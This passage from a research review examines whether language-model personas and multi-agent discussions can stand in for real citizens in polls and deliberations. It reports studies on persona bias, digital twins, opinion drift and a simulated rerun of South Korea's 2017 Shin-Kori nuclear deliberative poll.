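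Giving the model more information about each person helped only up to a point. With no persona at all, the average gap was 41 points. A prompt that only described the model as a Korean citizen brought it to 39, and adding sex, age, education and region brought it to 30. The life stories then left it at 31. These averages hide large swings. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose flood defences over renewables 1% of the time, while the full personas chose them 97% of the time, jumping over the public's 70%. On housing, the bare model was at 49%, close to the real 53%, and the personas pushed it to 98%. (The 49% may be luck. The order of the options was random, so a model that tended to pick the first one would also have ended up near half.)

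Changing the question format had an equally erratic effect. Only 12% of the GPT-6-sol personas preferred renewable technology when they had to choose between two statements. When the same personas ranked the survey's original options, and the researchers scored the answers using the survey's method for human respondents, 94% preferred it. Yet over the seven questions where the two formats can be compared, the average gap barely changed, from 29 to 31 points. In another version, personas rated each policy separately from 0 to 2. On seven of the eight questions, more than 99% of them gave at least some support to both sides, which is a poor starting point for a debate.

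Jang and colleagues ruled out two other explanations, the make-up of their persona pool and the use of Korean. Weighting the balanced pool to match the environmental survey's make-up only reduced the group gap on those questions from 25.0 to 24.2 points. To test the effect of language, they put five questions in English to 256 American personas and compared the answers with Pew's polls. On abortion, 97% of the GPT-6-sol personas took the side that 61% of Americans take, and the average gap over the five questions was 33 points. A better model might do better, since the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and did not include the strongest models of late 2026 among the six they tested. However, there was no progress from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-6-sol.

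### Tests by polling organisations

Pew Research Center published its own test in September 2026. Its researchers gave several models profiles of survey respondents to create digital twins of them, then compared the resulting synthetic surveys with high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and make especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults. They add in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of methods, had objected in a question-and-answer piece earlier that year that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

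The exaggerated group differences and the Korean results, where the direction of the differences was close to random, probably have a common source. Americans write a great deal about what Republicans and Democrats think, so a model can learn which side each group is on and then exaggerate the gap. Far less text explains how Koreans over 60 feel about recycling technology, so the model has to guess. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found support for the American half of this explanation. The models they tested relied heavily on partisan stereotypes, and there was much less evidence that the models made good use of people's other characteristics. The models also did badly on rarer subgroups, where a simulation would be most useful because real surveys contain few of their members.

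The polling company Verasight has repeatedly tested synthetic respondents, though it sells access to human ones and so has an interest in the outcome. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, synthetic samples in its first investigation came within four points of the population on common political questions. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the overall results.

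In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report four more experiments for Verasight using methods popular in the industry. One system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval every week and publish the answers, which a model can learn. A minipublic usually gets questions on which nobody has published polls, such as where a town should put its new waste plant.

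The experiments also tested whether a bigger simulated crowd helps. For a real random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ agrees, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or 4.4 points for 500 people and 1.4 points for 5,000 if opinion is evenly divided. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 agents to 5,000, the error went from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Nearly all of it came from the model's bias, which every additional agent shares. A proposal to simulate a debate among a million citizens is no more credible than one with a thousand.

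Elections suit the method better, because so much is known about voters. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with averages of ordinary polls on the same day in 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and the polling averages missed it by 6.4 (both figures are root mean square errors, which count large misses more heavily). With only 14 races, the 1.9-point difference is not decisive. Synthetic polling can get fairly close when predicting who will win a heavily polled race.

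### Flattened groups and embellished personas

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) offers two explanations for why models misrepresent groups. Most text on the internet doesn't state who wrote it, so a model learns what a blind person is like partly from sighted people's writing about blindness. When it speaks as a blind person, it may reproduce an outsider's idea of one, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. Flattening occurs because training rewards a model for giving high probability to likely continuations, so its answers cluster around what is typical for a group and leave out the unusual members. In studies with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups, Wang and colleagues found both problems in four models. Changing the prompts and settings reduced the problems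 but did not remove them.

Flattening is a bigger problem in a deliberation than in an opinion poll. A pollster who wants the average view of disabled residents can use four identical answers if they are close to that average. But a citizens' assembly may learn the most from a disabled resident who opposes an accessible-parking scheme, and a flattened simulation leaves that person out.

Describing each persona more fully, to make it an individual rather than a type, can make its answers less realistic if a model writes the description. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared personas based mainly on census facts with personas to which a model had added increasing amounts of detail. The more the model wrote, the further the simulated opinions moved from real ones, generally to the left. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election,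 the Democrats won every state when the most heavily embellished personas voted. Models tend to write likeable, public-spirited characters, and the opinions simulated for such characters predictably lean left.

Jang and colleagues found large swings on particular questions but no such steady worsening. Life stories make a transcript more vivid, and readers may mistake that vividness for accuracy.

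Even if personas matched the distribution of human answers to each question, they could still combine those answers in unrealistic ways. Real people hold odd combinations of views. For example, a churchgoer may want stricter gun laws and lower taxes. Political scientists call the degree to which one attitude predicts another "constraint". Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, on 52 questions. One of their measures of constraint is the share of variation in answers that a single underlying dimension, such as left against right, can account for. They conclude that personas distort the connections between attitudes. Deliberation depends on those connections because participants with mixed views are often the ones who can agree with different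 neighbours on different points.

### Twins of real individuals

Personas perform better when they contain a lot of information from the actual person. Park and colleagues (2024) held long interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to GPT-4o, which then answered the General Social Survey as that person. People don't answer surveys consistently themselves, so the researchers also had the participants take the survey twice and scored the twins against that standard:

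$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that the person repeats}}.$$

If a woman repeats 80% of her answers the second time and her twin matches 68% of her answers, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average relative accuracy of 85%, which is a good result, though it does not mean that the twins got 85% of the answers right. *AI-generated survey data* reports that the interviews also gave no advantage in predicting how people behaved in economic games, in which participants divide or invest small sums.

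Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University replaced the interview with a questionnaire. They collected answers to more than 500 questions from about 2,000 Americans and published the data so that others could build twins of the respondents. The questionnaire-based twins' relative accuracy on questions held back for testing was close to that of the interview-based twins.

Twins do much worse on other measures. *Digital twins, synthetic data, and how to not fool yourself*, a summary of Columbia's work by the market-research firm PSB Insights, puts the average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's below 0.20. The twins preserved broad patterns in the population, such as which options were more popular, better than differences between people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* takes its title from distortions of this kind. In September 2026, *AI agents not ready to replace humans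 in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) still reported that twins did not replicate the views of the people they stood for.

Twins can have high accuracy even when their answers correlate poorly with those of the people they represent. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people support free school meals, and all 100 twins answer that they do. The twins are right 90% of the time, but their answers don't show which ten people disagree. On questions with a large majority, a twin can score well just by giving the majority's answer. To speak for a particular citizen, it must also be right when that citizen disagrees with the majority.

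Twins also do little to solve the practical problem simulation is meant to address. To build one, an organiser has to find a citizen, get her consent, and interview her at length or ask her hundreds of questions. The organiser could ask her about the policy as well. A twin saves effort only if it can be reused for many later questions, and those are the furthest from what the interview covered.

### Predicting the results of experiments

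The most impressive results come from a different task, predicting the results of survey experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups of people, for instance an argument for a carbon tax to one group and nothing to another, and measure the difference between the groups' answers, called the treatment effect. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each text and calculated the effects from the simulated answers.

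*AI Forecasting*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects in an earlier version of the study with slightly different counts. The model did as well as human forecasters or better. It was also accurate on unpublished experiments, which could not have been in its training data, so memory doesn't explain the result. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and specialised training can improve on general-purpose models. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies excluded from its training, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than its base model's.

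This record has gaps. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review of the field, points to economic field experiments, where models also predict many outcomes but predict poorly on gender, ethnicity and social norms. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, found a more systematic fault when they used GPT-4 to repeat 154 published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced about three quarters of the main effects, but its effects tended to be too large. It also produced effects in roughly 70% of the cases where the original researchers had found none, so a simulated public with the same bias would react to arguments that don't affect real people.

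Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, cautions that a system can predict human responses without understanding them. A more immediate problem for someone planning a simulated deliberation is that a model can predict effects well and still misrepresent the population.

### From treatment effects to the people in the room

A treatment effect is a difference, and errors that are the same in both groups drop out of a difference. Let $y_1$ be the average answer of people who read an argument, $y_0$ the average of those who did not, and $b$ the model's bias on the question. The simulated effect is then

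$$(y_1 + b) - (y_0 + b) = y_1 - y_0,$$

which is correct however large $b$ is. If an argument raises real support for a policy from 40% to 46%, and simulated support from 85% to 91%, the model has predicted the effect perfectly. It has also turned a minority into an overwhelming majority.

Correlation also doesn't show whether predicted effects are the right size. If every predicted effect were twice its true size, the correlation would still be a perfect 1, because it only measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects. That is good enough for a campaign choosing the best of five leaflets. According to *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), simulated answers that statistically resemble human ones also do not prove that a model can predict an intervention's effects. Researchers have to test separately whether a model gives realistic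 answers and whether it predicts effects.

The composition of a deliberating group depends on the quantities that the subtraction removes. Take the Korean housing question, on which 53% of the public and 98% of the GPT-6-sol personas preferred easier loans. If an organiser draws six people at random and a share $p$ of the population is on one side, the probability that the group contains at least one person from each side is

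$$1 - p^6 - (1-p)^6.$$

About 97% of groups drawn from the real public would have a disagreement to discuss, compared with about 11% of groups of personas. An organiser can balance the seats by hand, but the kinds of people who then fill the dissenters' seats depend on group differences that the model gets wrong about half the time. If she has a sample of real answers, she could also use it to correct the proportions, but this would not tell her what the missing dissenters would have said.

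## Controlled experiments: what makes simulated participants change their minds

If an organiser chooses the dissenting agents by hand, the discussion will have two sides, and many of the agents will usually have switched sides by the end. If people did this, we would attribute it at least partly to what they heard. Agents may switch for other reasons, and researchers can check with experiments that would be impossible in a citizens' assembly, such as rerunning a discussion without letting any participant see what the others say.

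### The pull of the model's own leaning

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues had agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They generated life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. They also added a "default" agent, whose whole persona was "You are an American", to show the model's ratings with no party assigned. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. These ratings were not included in the conversation.

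Across 40 GPT-3.5 debates per topic, the default agent's average rating hardly changed, while the partisans' ratings moved towards it. On three topics, the default agent's rating was closer to the Democrat's, so the Republican's moved further. On immigration, the default agent's rating was between the two, and both partisans moved towards the middle.

The partisans drifted the same way when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent, so its persuasiveness cannot fully explain the drift. Two simulated Republicans talking only to each other became more moderate. In an experiment in England by Hobolt and colleagues, by contrast, Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing politics with supporters of their own party.

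Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model but kept the personas. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on the 2,000 answers, and reran the debates. All three agents, including the Democrat, now rated climate change less serious and illegal immigration more serious. The model is old, but this is the most direct evidence that a model's leaning influences the positions agents reach in a simulated debate.

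Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, saw a similar drift on questions with a known answer. Ten agents took turns writing and reading short posts, and their opinions were scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). In one run, all ten began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, but their average score ended at −1.3. In a control condition, the agents stated their opinion ten times without interacting, and their answers also tended to move towards the truth.

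Adding a sentence to the prompt was enough to counteract the drift and keep the agents from reaching a consensus. When Chuang and colleagues told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs, the final spread of opinions on false claims roughly doubled, from a standard deviation of 0.60 to 1.24.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) at University College London repeated the partisan debates with five other models. They had a separate model score what the agents said instead of asking the agents for ratings. The Republicans again moved towards the neutral agent, while the Democrats mostly stayed where they were. Two agents of the same party radicalised each other in a few debates when a neutral agent joined them, but not when they debated alone. The first speaker's party also influenced the opening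 rounds, though this effect had mostly gone by the closing statements.

### Do newer models listen to one another?

Recent experiments seem to disagree about what makes simulated participants change their minds. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, debate 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three, without personas. The models marked 71 to 96% of their replies as strong agreement on turns when they were told to seek common ground, but only 10 to 19% on turns when they were told to stress-test every position. Yet their final answer matched their first in 92 to 97% of comparisons.

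This stability may be because a model without a persona starts from its own leaning, so it has no other position to drift toward. It may also be because every prompt included the models' initial answers. After an objection, however, one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, usually went from completely agreeing with its own earlier statement to mostly agreeing with it, even though it kept its answer.

Other researchers find that simulated participants influence each other too much. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans who stated an opinion privately, exchanged posts and chats, and stated it again. They then built a digital twin of each person, gave it that person's initial opinion and reasons, and simulated the same discussions. The twins' opinions converged more than the people's did, and the twins were too sensitive to what their partners thought. Fine-tuning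 on the human conversations reduced the excess. The twins answered on a six-point scale, so a step from "certainly agree" to "lean agree" counted as a change, which a two-way choice would not have registered.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) puts a number on the influence by fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for how opinions spread. If $x_i(k)$ is agent $i$'s opinion after round $k$, then

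$$x_i(k+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k) + (1-\lambda)\,x_i(0),$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. The susceptibility $\lambda$ is 0 for an agent that never leaves its initial opinion and 1 for an agent that goes entirely by the group's current opinions. The fitted values ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, which would make the agents extremely impressionable.

However, a good fit does not prove that the agents influenced one another. If the model draws every agent towards the same point, their opinions will converge even if each agent ignores the others. An averaging formula can describe this convergence well if that point lies within the range of the starting opinions. It fails if the point lies outside that range, because an average always lies within the range of its inputs.

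Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found such failures when three agents discussed medical diagnoses. Agents often became more confident in the correct disease than any of them had been at the start. Pokharel and Dantu therefore added a hidden anchor $b_i$, a fixed point that attracts the agent whatever the others say:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) - \alpha \sum_j \big(x_i(k)-x_j(k)\big) - \beta_i\big(x_i(k)-b_i\big).$$

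Here the sum covers the agents whose answers agent $i$ can see, $\alpha$ is the strength of their influence, and $\beta_i$ is the strength of the anchor's influence. On runs held back for testing, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in Llama-3.1-70B's changes of opinion, compared with about 5% for averaging alone. It was no better than averaging for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The anchors had about equally strong influence in all three models, but Llama's were furthest from the agents' initial opinions. Anchors may also work differently on policy questions, which have no correct answer that a model could have learned.

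### Discussions with and without other people in them

Jang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately, using rooms of six agents with Korean personas. Seven questions had enough personas on both sides to fill evenly split rooms. On these questions, 35 to 50% of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, and on six of them the even split became a clear majority.

The 50% rate of changed minds is less impressive than it sounds. When a group starts split three against three and ends unanimous, half its members must have changed sides. A model that leads every agent to the same answer will therefore produce this rate regardless of what the agents say.

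Jang and colleagues also tested rooms in which all six agents started on the same side. On six of the seven questions, rooms ended with similar splits whether they began evenly divided or unanimous for either side. In the starkest case, GPT-6-luna's agents discussed whether to expand childcare support or improve the curriculum, and rooms that began unanimous for the curriculum ended unanimous for childcare. These rooms had no childcare supporters to persuade the others, although the prompt named both positions. The starting mix mattered more on some other questions. When GPT-6-luna's agents compared renewable with recycling technology, rooms that began unanimous for renewables stayed unanimous, while rooms that began unanimous for recycling ended with an average of 2.3 supporters of renewables.

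In the most informative control, the sealed monologue, the same agents never see one another's turns. The table shows how many of the six GPT-6-sol agents, on average, supported the first-named policy after three rounds. Every room started with three supporters.

| Choice | Discussion | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties over voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
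| Flood and heat defences over renewable energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable technology over recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare support over a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved housing for families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was less than half an agent, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. In the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the difference could be as large as 0.7 agents.

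In the other control, agents answered the survey again without anyone speaking. Even at temperature 0, GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers, and the other models changed between 5 and 30%. The same instability occurs on questions with correct answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models changed their answer to such questions in 1,923 of 5,200 cases when asked to reflect again with no information about their peers. Studies that count these changes as conformity will greatly overestimate how often models conform.

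Repeating the survey left Jang and colleagues' rooms close to their even starting split because agents changed their answers in both directions, so repeated questioning alone doesn't explain the new majorities. Agents don't need to hear one another for those majorities to form, since they also formed when agents gave monologues. The monologues add the agent's own speech to the repeated survey, so an agent's own words are enough to produce most of the shift.

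This does not prove that the other agents had no influence in the discussions. An argument from a neighbour could have pushed an agent towards the position that it would have reached by talking to itself. To look for such influence, Jang and colleagues compared the final count in each discussion with the count in the matching monologue, then subtracted the difference that arises from simply running the monologue twice:

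$$\text{excess} = |\text{discussion} - \text{monologue}| - |\text{monologue} - \text{repeat monologue}|.$$

For GPT-6-sol, the excess was 0.32 agents per room. It was between 0.2 and 0.6 in all six models, and clearly above zero in five of them. Peers therefore do have an effect, but its direction differs between rooms, so it mostly cancels out in the average. For GPT-6-sol, the excess was greatest (1.2 agents per room) on penalties versus voluntary efforts, the one question on which its personas were fairly evenly divided. Perhaps a peer's argument can change an agent's position only when the model doesn't already lean strongly to one side.

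### Reminding agents which side they are on

When Jang and colleagues restated an agent's own survey answer in its first speaking prompt ("You support the … side"), the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to 0%. In the other models, the share fell from 40–49% to 1–15%. Having the agent argue for its side in an opening statement reduced side changes about as much.

The researchers repeated the comparison, but this time they assigned each agent a starting side, following the pattern of opinion in the human surveys. When they didn't tell the agents which side they had been assigned, 48 to 50% "changed sides" in every model, even though the agents had never chosen the position they were recorded as abandoning. That rate was about the same as for agents that started from their own survey answers. When the prompt stated the assigned side, between 1 and 27% moved.

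The reminder appeared only once, in the first speaking prompt, yet its effect lasted until the final survey. To find out why, Jang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol agents open by arguing for an assigned side, then hid parts of the transcript when surveying the agents. No agent left its side when it could see the full transcript, and hiding the turns of another agent on the same side made no difference. When the agents' own turns were hidden, they began changing positions again, and 47% ended on the other side.

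In a larger test of all six models, hiding the agent's own turns again increased opinion change. Between 32 and 65% of agents changed sides in five of the models, but only 14 to 26% did in GPT-6-sol. Something else in the transcript must therefore also help keep that model's agents from changing sides.

These results suggest that agents change their position or keep it through the same process, in which their later survey answers follow what they have already said. An agent given a reminder defends the stated side in its first turn, while an agent without one takes whatever position the model generates.

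### The same argument from four sources

Jang and colleagues tested this dependence on the agent's own words more directly with the agents they had built for the Korean nuclear poll. Each agent read summaries of both sides, chose one side, and then received a single argument for the other. Only the label on the argument varied. It attributed the argument to the agent's own last turn, to an expert on the issue, or to another participant in the agent's group. In a fourth condition, the argument had no label. The table shows the percentage of agents that switched sides.

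| Model | Another participant | Expert | No source | Agent's own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

In every model, the argument was less effective when credited to a fellow participant than when it had no source. The true effect of a participant's argument may be smaller than the table shows, because repeating a survey changes 5 to 30% of answers anyway and the test had no condition without an argument.

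After reading both sides and making a choice, more than 80% of agents reversed it when shown a reason labelled as their own, which the researchers had taken from another simulation. In five of the six models, the same reason had the least effect when it was labelled as another citizen's. This is nearly the worst possible pattern for a deliberation, where people are supposed to consider what others tell them.

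*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports the same kind of effect in three other models. Relabelling a peer's message as the receiving agent's own earlier reply, with the text unchanged, shifted the balance between the possible answers by 0.75 to 1.30 logits. (A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. For an agent split evenly between two answers, a shift of this size raises the probability of one of them from 50% to somewhere between 68 and 79%.)

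In the same experiments, the researchers separated each peer's message into its final answer and its reasoning. The reasoning accounted for about 69% of the influence. A model can therefore respond to the content of another agent's argument, but who appears to have written it also matters a great deal.

### Which explanations survive

Jang and colleagues did not identify the mechanism behind their results, but they list several possibilities. The source-label test best fits self-consistency, meaning that agents choose whatever agrees with their earlier statements. A language model could do this by continuing the text, without anything like human stubbornness. If a character has just argued for halting a reactor, the most likely continuation is that the same character votes to halt it. What another character said is much weaker evidence about that vote.

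Another possible explanation is self-persuasion. People who write down reasons for a position sometimes come to believe it, and an agent that repeatedly produces reasons might move in a similar way. The label test shows that the agent doesn't have to write the reasons itself, since text it didn't write also works. But the test leaves open whether the reasons matter or only the side they support. *Who Convinced Whom?* separated the two in messages from peers. Deleting either the reasons or the conclusion from an agent's own turns would settle the question, but Jang and colleagues have not tried this.

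A restated position might also work as an instruction. "You support the … side" can be read as a description of a citizen's current opinion or as a role to play. If the model treats it as a role, it would defend that side however good the counterarguments were. This can't be the full explanation, because the label test contained no such line, but it might still explain why the first turn defends the stated side so reliably. Researchers could compare the current wording with something like "You chose this earlier and may change your mind", though this is so far untested.

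The model's own leaning could explain where agents move when nothing keeps them at their starting positions. The fine-tuning experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues supports this, as do the unanimous rooms that switched sides. But this leaning can't simply be the answer the model gives without a persona. Without one, GPT-6-sol almost never put flood defences ahead of renewable energy, yet most of its personas favoured flood defences from the start, and its rooms ended almost unanimously in favour of them. That model's agents end up closer to the answer it gives for a typical Korean persona.

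Even this version does not fit GPT-4.1-mini. On housing, the model without a persona never chose easier loans, and only 23% of its personas did, but its rooms ended with about four supporters out of six regardless of how many they started with. Something about discussing the question, or having the agent speak at all, must have shifted the answer, but nobody has yet shown what.

### What a transcript can show about persuasion

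In a simulated discussion about closing a main street to cars, an agent playing a shopkeeper might oppose the plan in the first survey, hear a pensioner describe crossing the road with a walking frame, say that this has changed his view, and support the plan in the last survey. To know whether the pensioner persuaded him, as it appears, an official reading the discussion would need to know what the shopkeeper would have said if the pensioner had never spoken.

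Across the six models that Jang and colleagues tested, agents changed sides in 41 to 50% of seats in discussions and in 39 to 44% of seats in sealed monologues. Because agents change their minds almost as often alone, the official can infer very little about the cause of a change from seeing it happen. She also can't rely on the shopkeeper's explanation, since Qian's experiments show that an instruction about tone can easily produce expressions of agreement while the underlying answers stay the same. Judges gave rooms where nobody changed sides about the same scores as other rooms on most measures of discussion quality, so the quality of the writing doesn't help her either.

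Some researchers have responded by taking the opinion out of the language model's hands. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, point out that an agent can sound more moderate because it accepted an argument, drifted from its persona, echoed its partner or reverted to the model's bias, and that the transcript looks the same in each case. In their system, a separate program extracts every argument, scores its strength and calculates the agent's stance. The language model then writes a reply to match that stance. The calculation is

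$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln(1 + s_i\gamma_i), \qquad S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-L}} - 1,$$

where $p_i$ is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, $s_i$ is its strength from 0 to 1, and $S$ is the stance from −1 to +1. The weight $\gamma_i$ equals a setting called anchoring for the arguments that an agent starts with, and a setting called uptake for those it hears later. Take an agent that starts with three arguments in favour, each of strength 0.8, and has anchoring of 0.7. Its stance is 0.58. If it hears two equally strong arguments against, its stance falls to 0.37 with uptake of 0.4, and to 0.08 with uptake of 1.

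Some simulations let researchers trace a participant's change of mind to a particular argument, but their designers decide in advance how persuadable the participant is. In a debate about compulsory voting, Yang and colleagues moved a GPT-4o-mini agent's final stance from +0.81 to −0.49 just by raising its uptake. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) can likewise produce consensus, lasting disagreement or the influence of a committed minority by changing one number for stubbornness. Such systems are useful for exploring what would happen if people were open-minded to a given degree, but they can't show how open-minded people are.

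That has to come from human data, and people's opinion changes are hard to fit. Yang and colleagues replayed the arguments that 2,495 participants had received in the DEBATE discussions. More than half of the participants (1,379) had not changed their opinion, 542 had moved in the direction of the arguments they received, and 400 had moved the other way. Applied to everyone, the formula predicted final opinions with a typical error of 0.466 on the scale from −1 to +1, only slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody would change.

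## Comparisons with real deliberations

Researchers can check a simulated deliberation directly only against a real one whose participants answered surveys before and after it. Jang and colleagues found such surveys for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll and reran a simplified version of the poll with agents.

### The Shin-Kori poll

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The reactors were already 28.8% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion. After a public outcry over the wasted money and lost jobs, Moon handed the decision to a deliberative poll and promised to follow its result.

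According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, a committee surveyed about 20,000 people by phone. Between 5,000 and 6,000 of them, depending on the account, were willing to take part. The committee drew 500 at random from groups defined by sex, age and opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. They had about a month to prepare, with a 70-page book, 11 online lectures and experts who answered their questions. Each side wrote its own chapter of the book, and half the copies had those two chapters in reverse order.

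The participants then spent three days together in October. In each of four sessions, they heard presentations from both sides, talked for an hour in moderated groups of nine or ten, and then asked both sides their groups' questions. Many complained that an hour was too short, especially since each group used part of it to agree on its questions.

The committee surveyed the panel four times. The table shows percentages from the three relevant surveys, or waves, taken from Jang and colleagues and from *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), a study of the panel's answers.

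| Survey | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information (wave 1) | 36.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| After the study period (wave 3) | 44.7 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 59.3 |
| After the three-day forum (wave 4) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 3.3 | 59.2 |

About a fifth of the panel made up its mind at the forum, although the last column doesn't show it. According to the 2021 study, 362 people already had a side when the forum began. At the end, 345 of them still held it, and only 11 had switched to the other side. Of the 109 who began undecided, 64 chose to resume construction and 36 to halt it. They split much as the others already had, so the overall balance stayed the same. These head counts differ slightly from the published percentages, presumably because the committee weighted its figures. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public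 Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) also attributes the growth in support for resuming to people who had been undecided.

When the panel members had to make a final choice, 59.5% voted to resume construction, but 53.2% also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. Moon accepted both conclusions, letting construction resume and ruling out new reactors. A simulation that lets its agents choose only "resume" or "halt" could not have produced both conclusions.

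### Rebuilding the panel with agents

Jang and colleagues built their 498 agents from five facts about each phone-survey respondent and left out the respondent's opinion on the reactors. The agents answered a question about the reactors, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again. They then discussed the question for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In a separate run, the same agents gave monologues without seeing what the others said.

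The table shows the percentage that chose to resume construction. The agents had to pick a side, so the comparable figures for the real panel leave out the undecided.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
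| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% across the six simulations, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5's was statistically indistinguishable from the real panel's. All six ended with a majority for halting construction, although GPT-4.1-mini's was very narrow. The real panel recommended resuming it, so an official who relied on any of the simulations would have told the president that the public wanted the opposite.

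The final figures were 10 to 29 points too low. Assuming that the panel's opinion would not change after the phone survey would have produced an error of 2.2 points. Discussion didn't help much. The discussions and the monologues ended within 9 points of each other in every model, and the monologues ended closer to the real panel in four of the six.

The middle column shows how easily a simulation can look accurate by accident when it is checked against only one survey. After reading the summaries, Qwen-3.8-flash's agents were at 61.4%, only two points from the real panel. But the agents had come down from 89%, while the panel had gone up from 57%, and the agents then fell another 18 points.

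The agents also seem to have changed sides too often. Between the summaries and the end of the discussion, 14% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed their answer, as did 26 to 35% of the other models' agents. Only 3% of the real participants who already had a side switched to the other one. That comparison is a little unfair, because the agents could not answer "undecided", and some real participants might also have switched if the committee had made them choose earlier. But even if every undecided person who later chose a side had first leaned the other way, only 24% of the people who ended with a side would have switched, a smaller share than in five of the six models.

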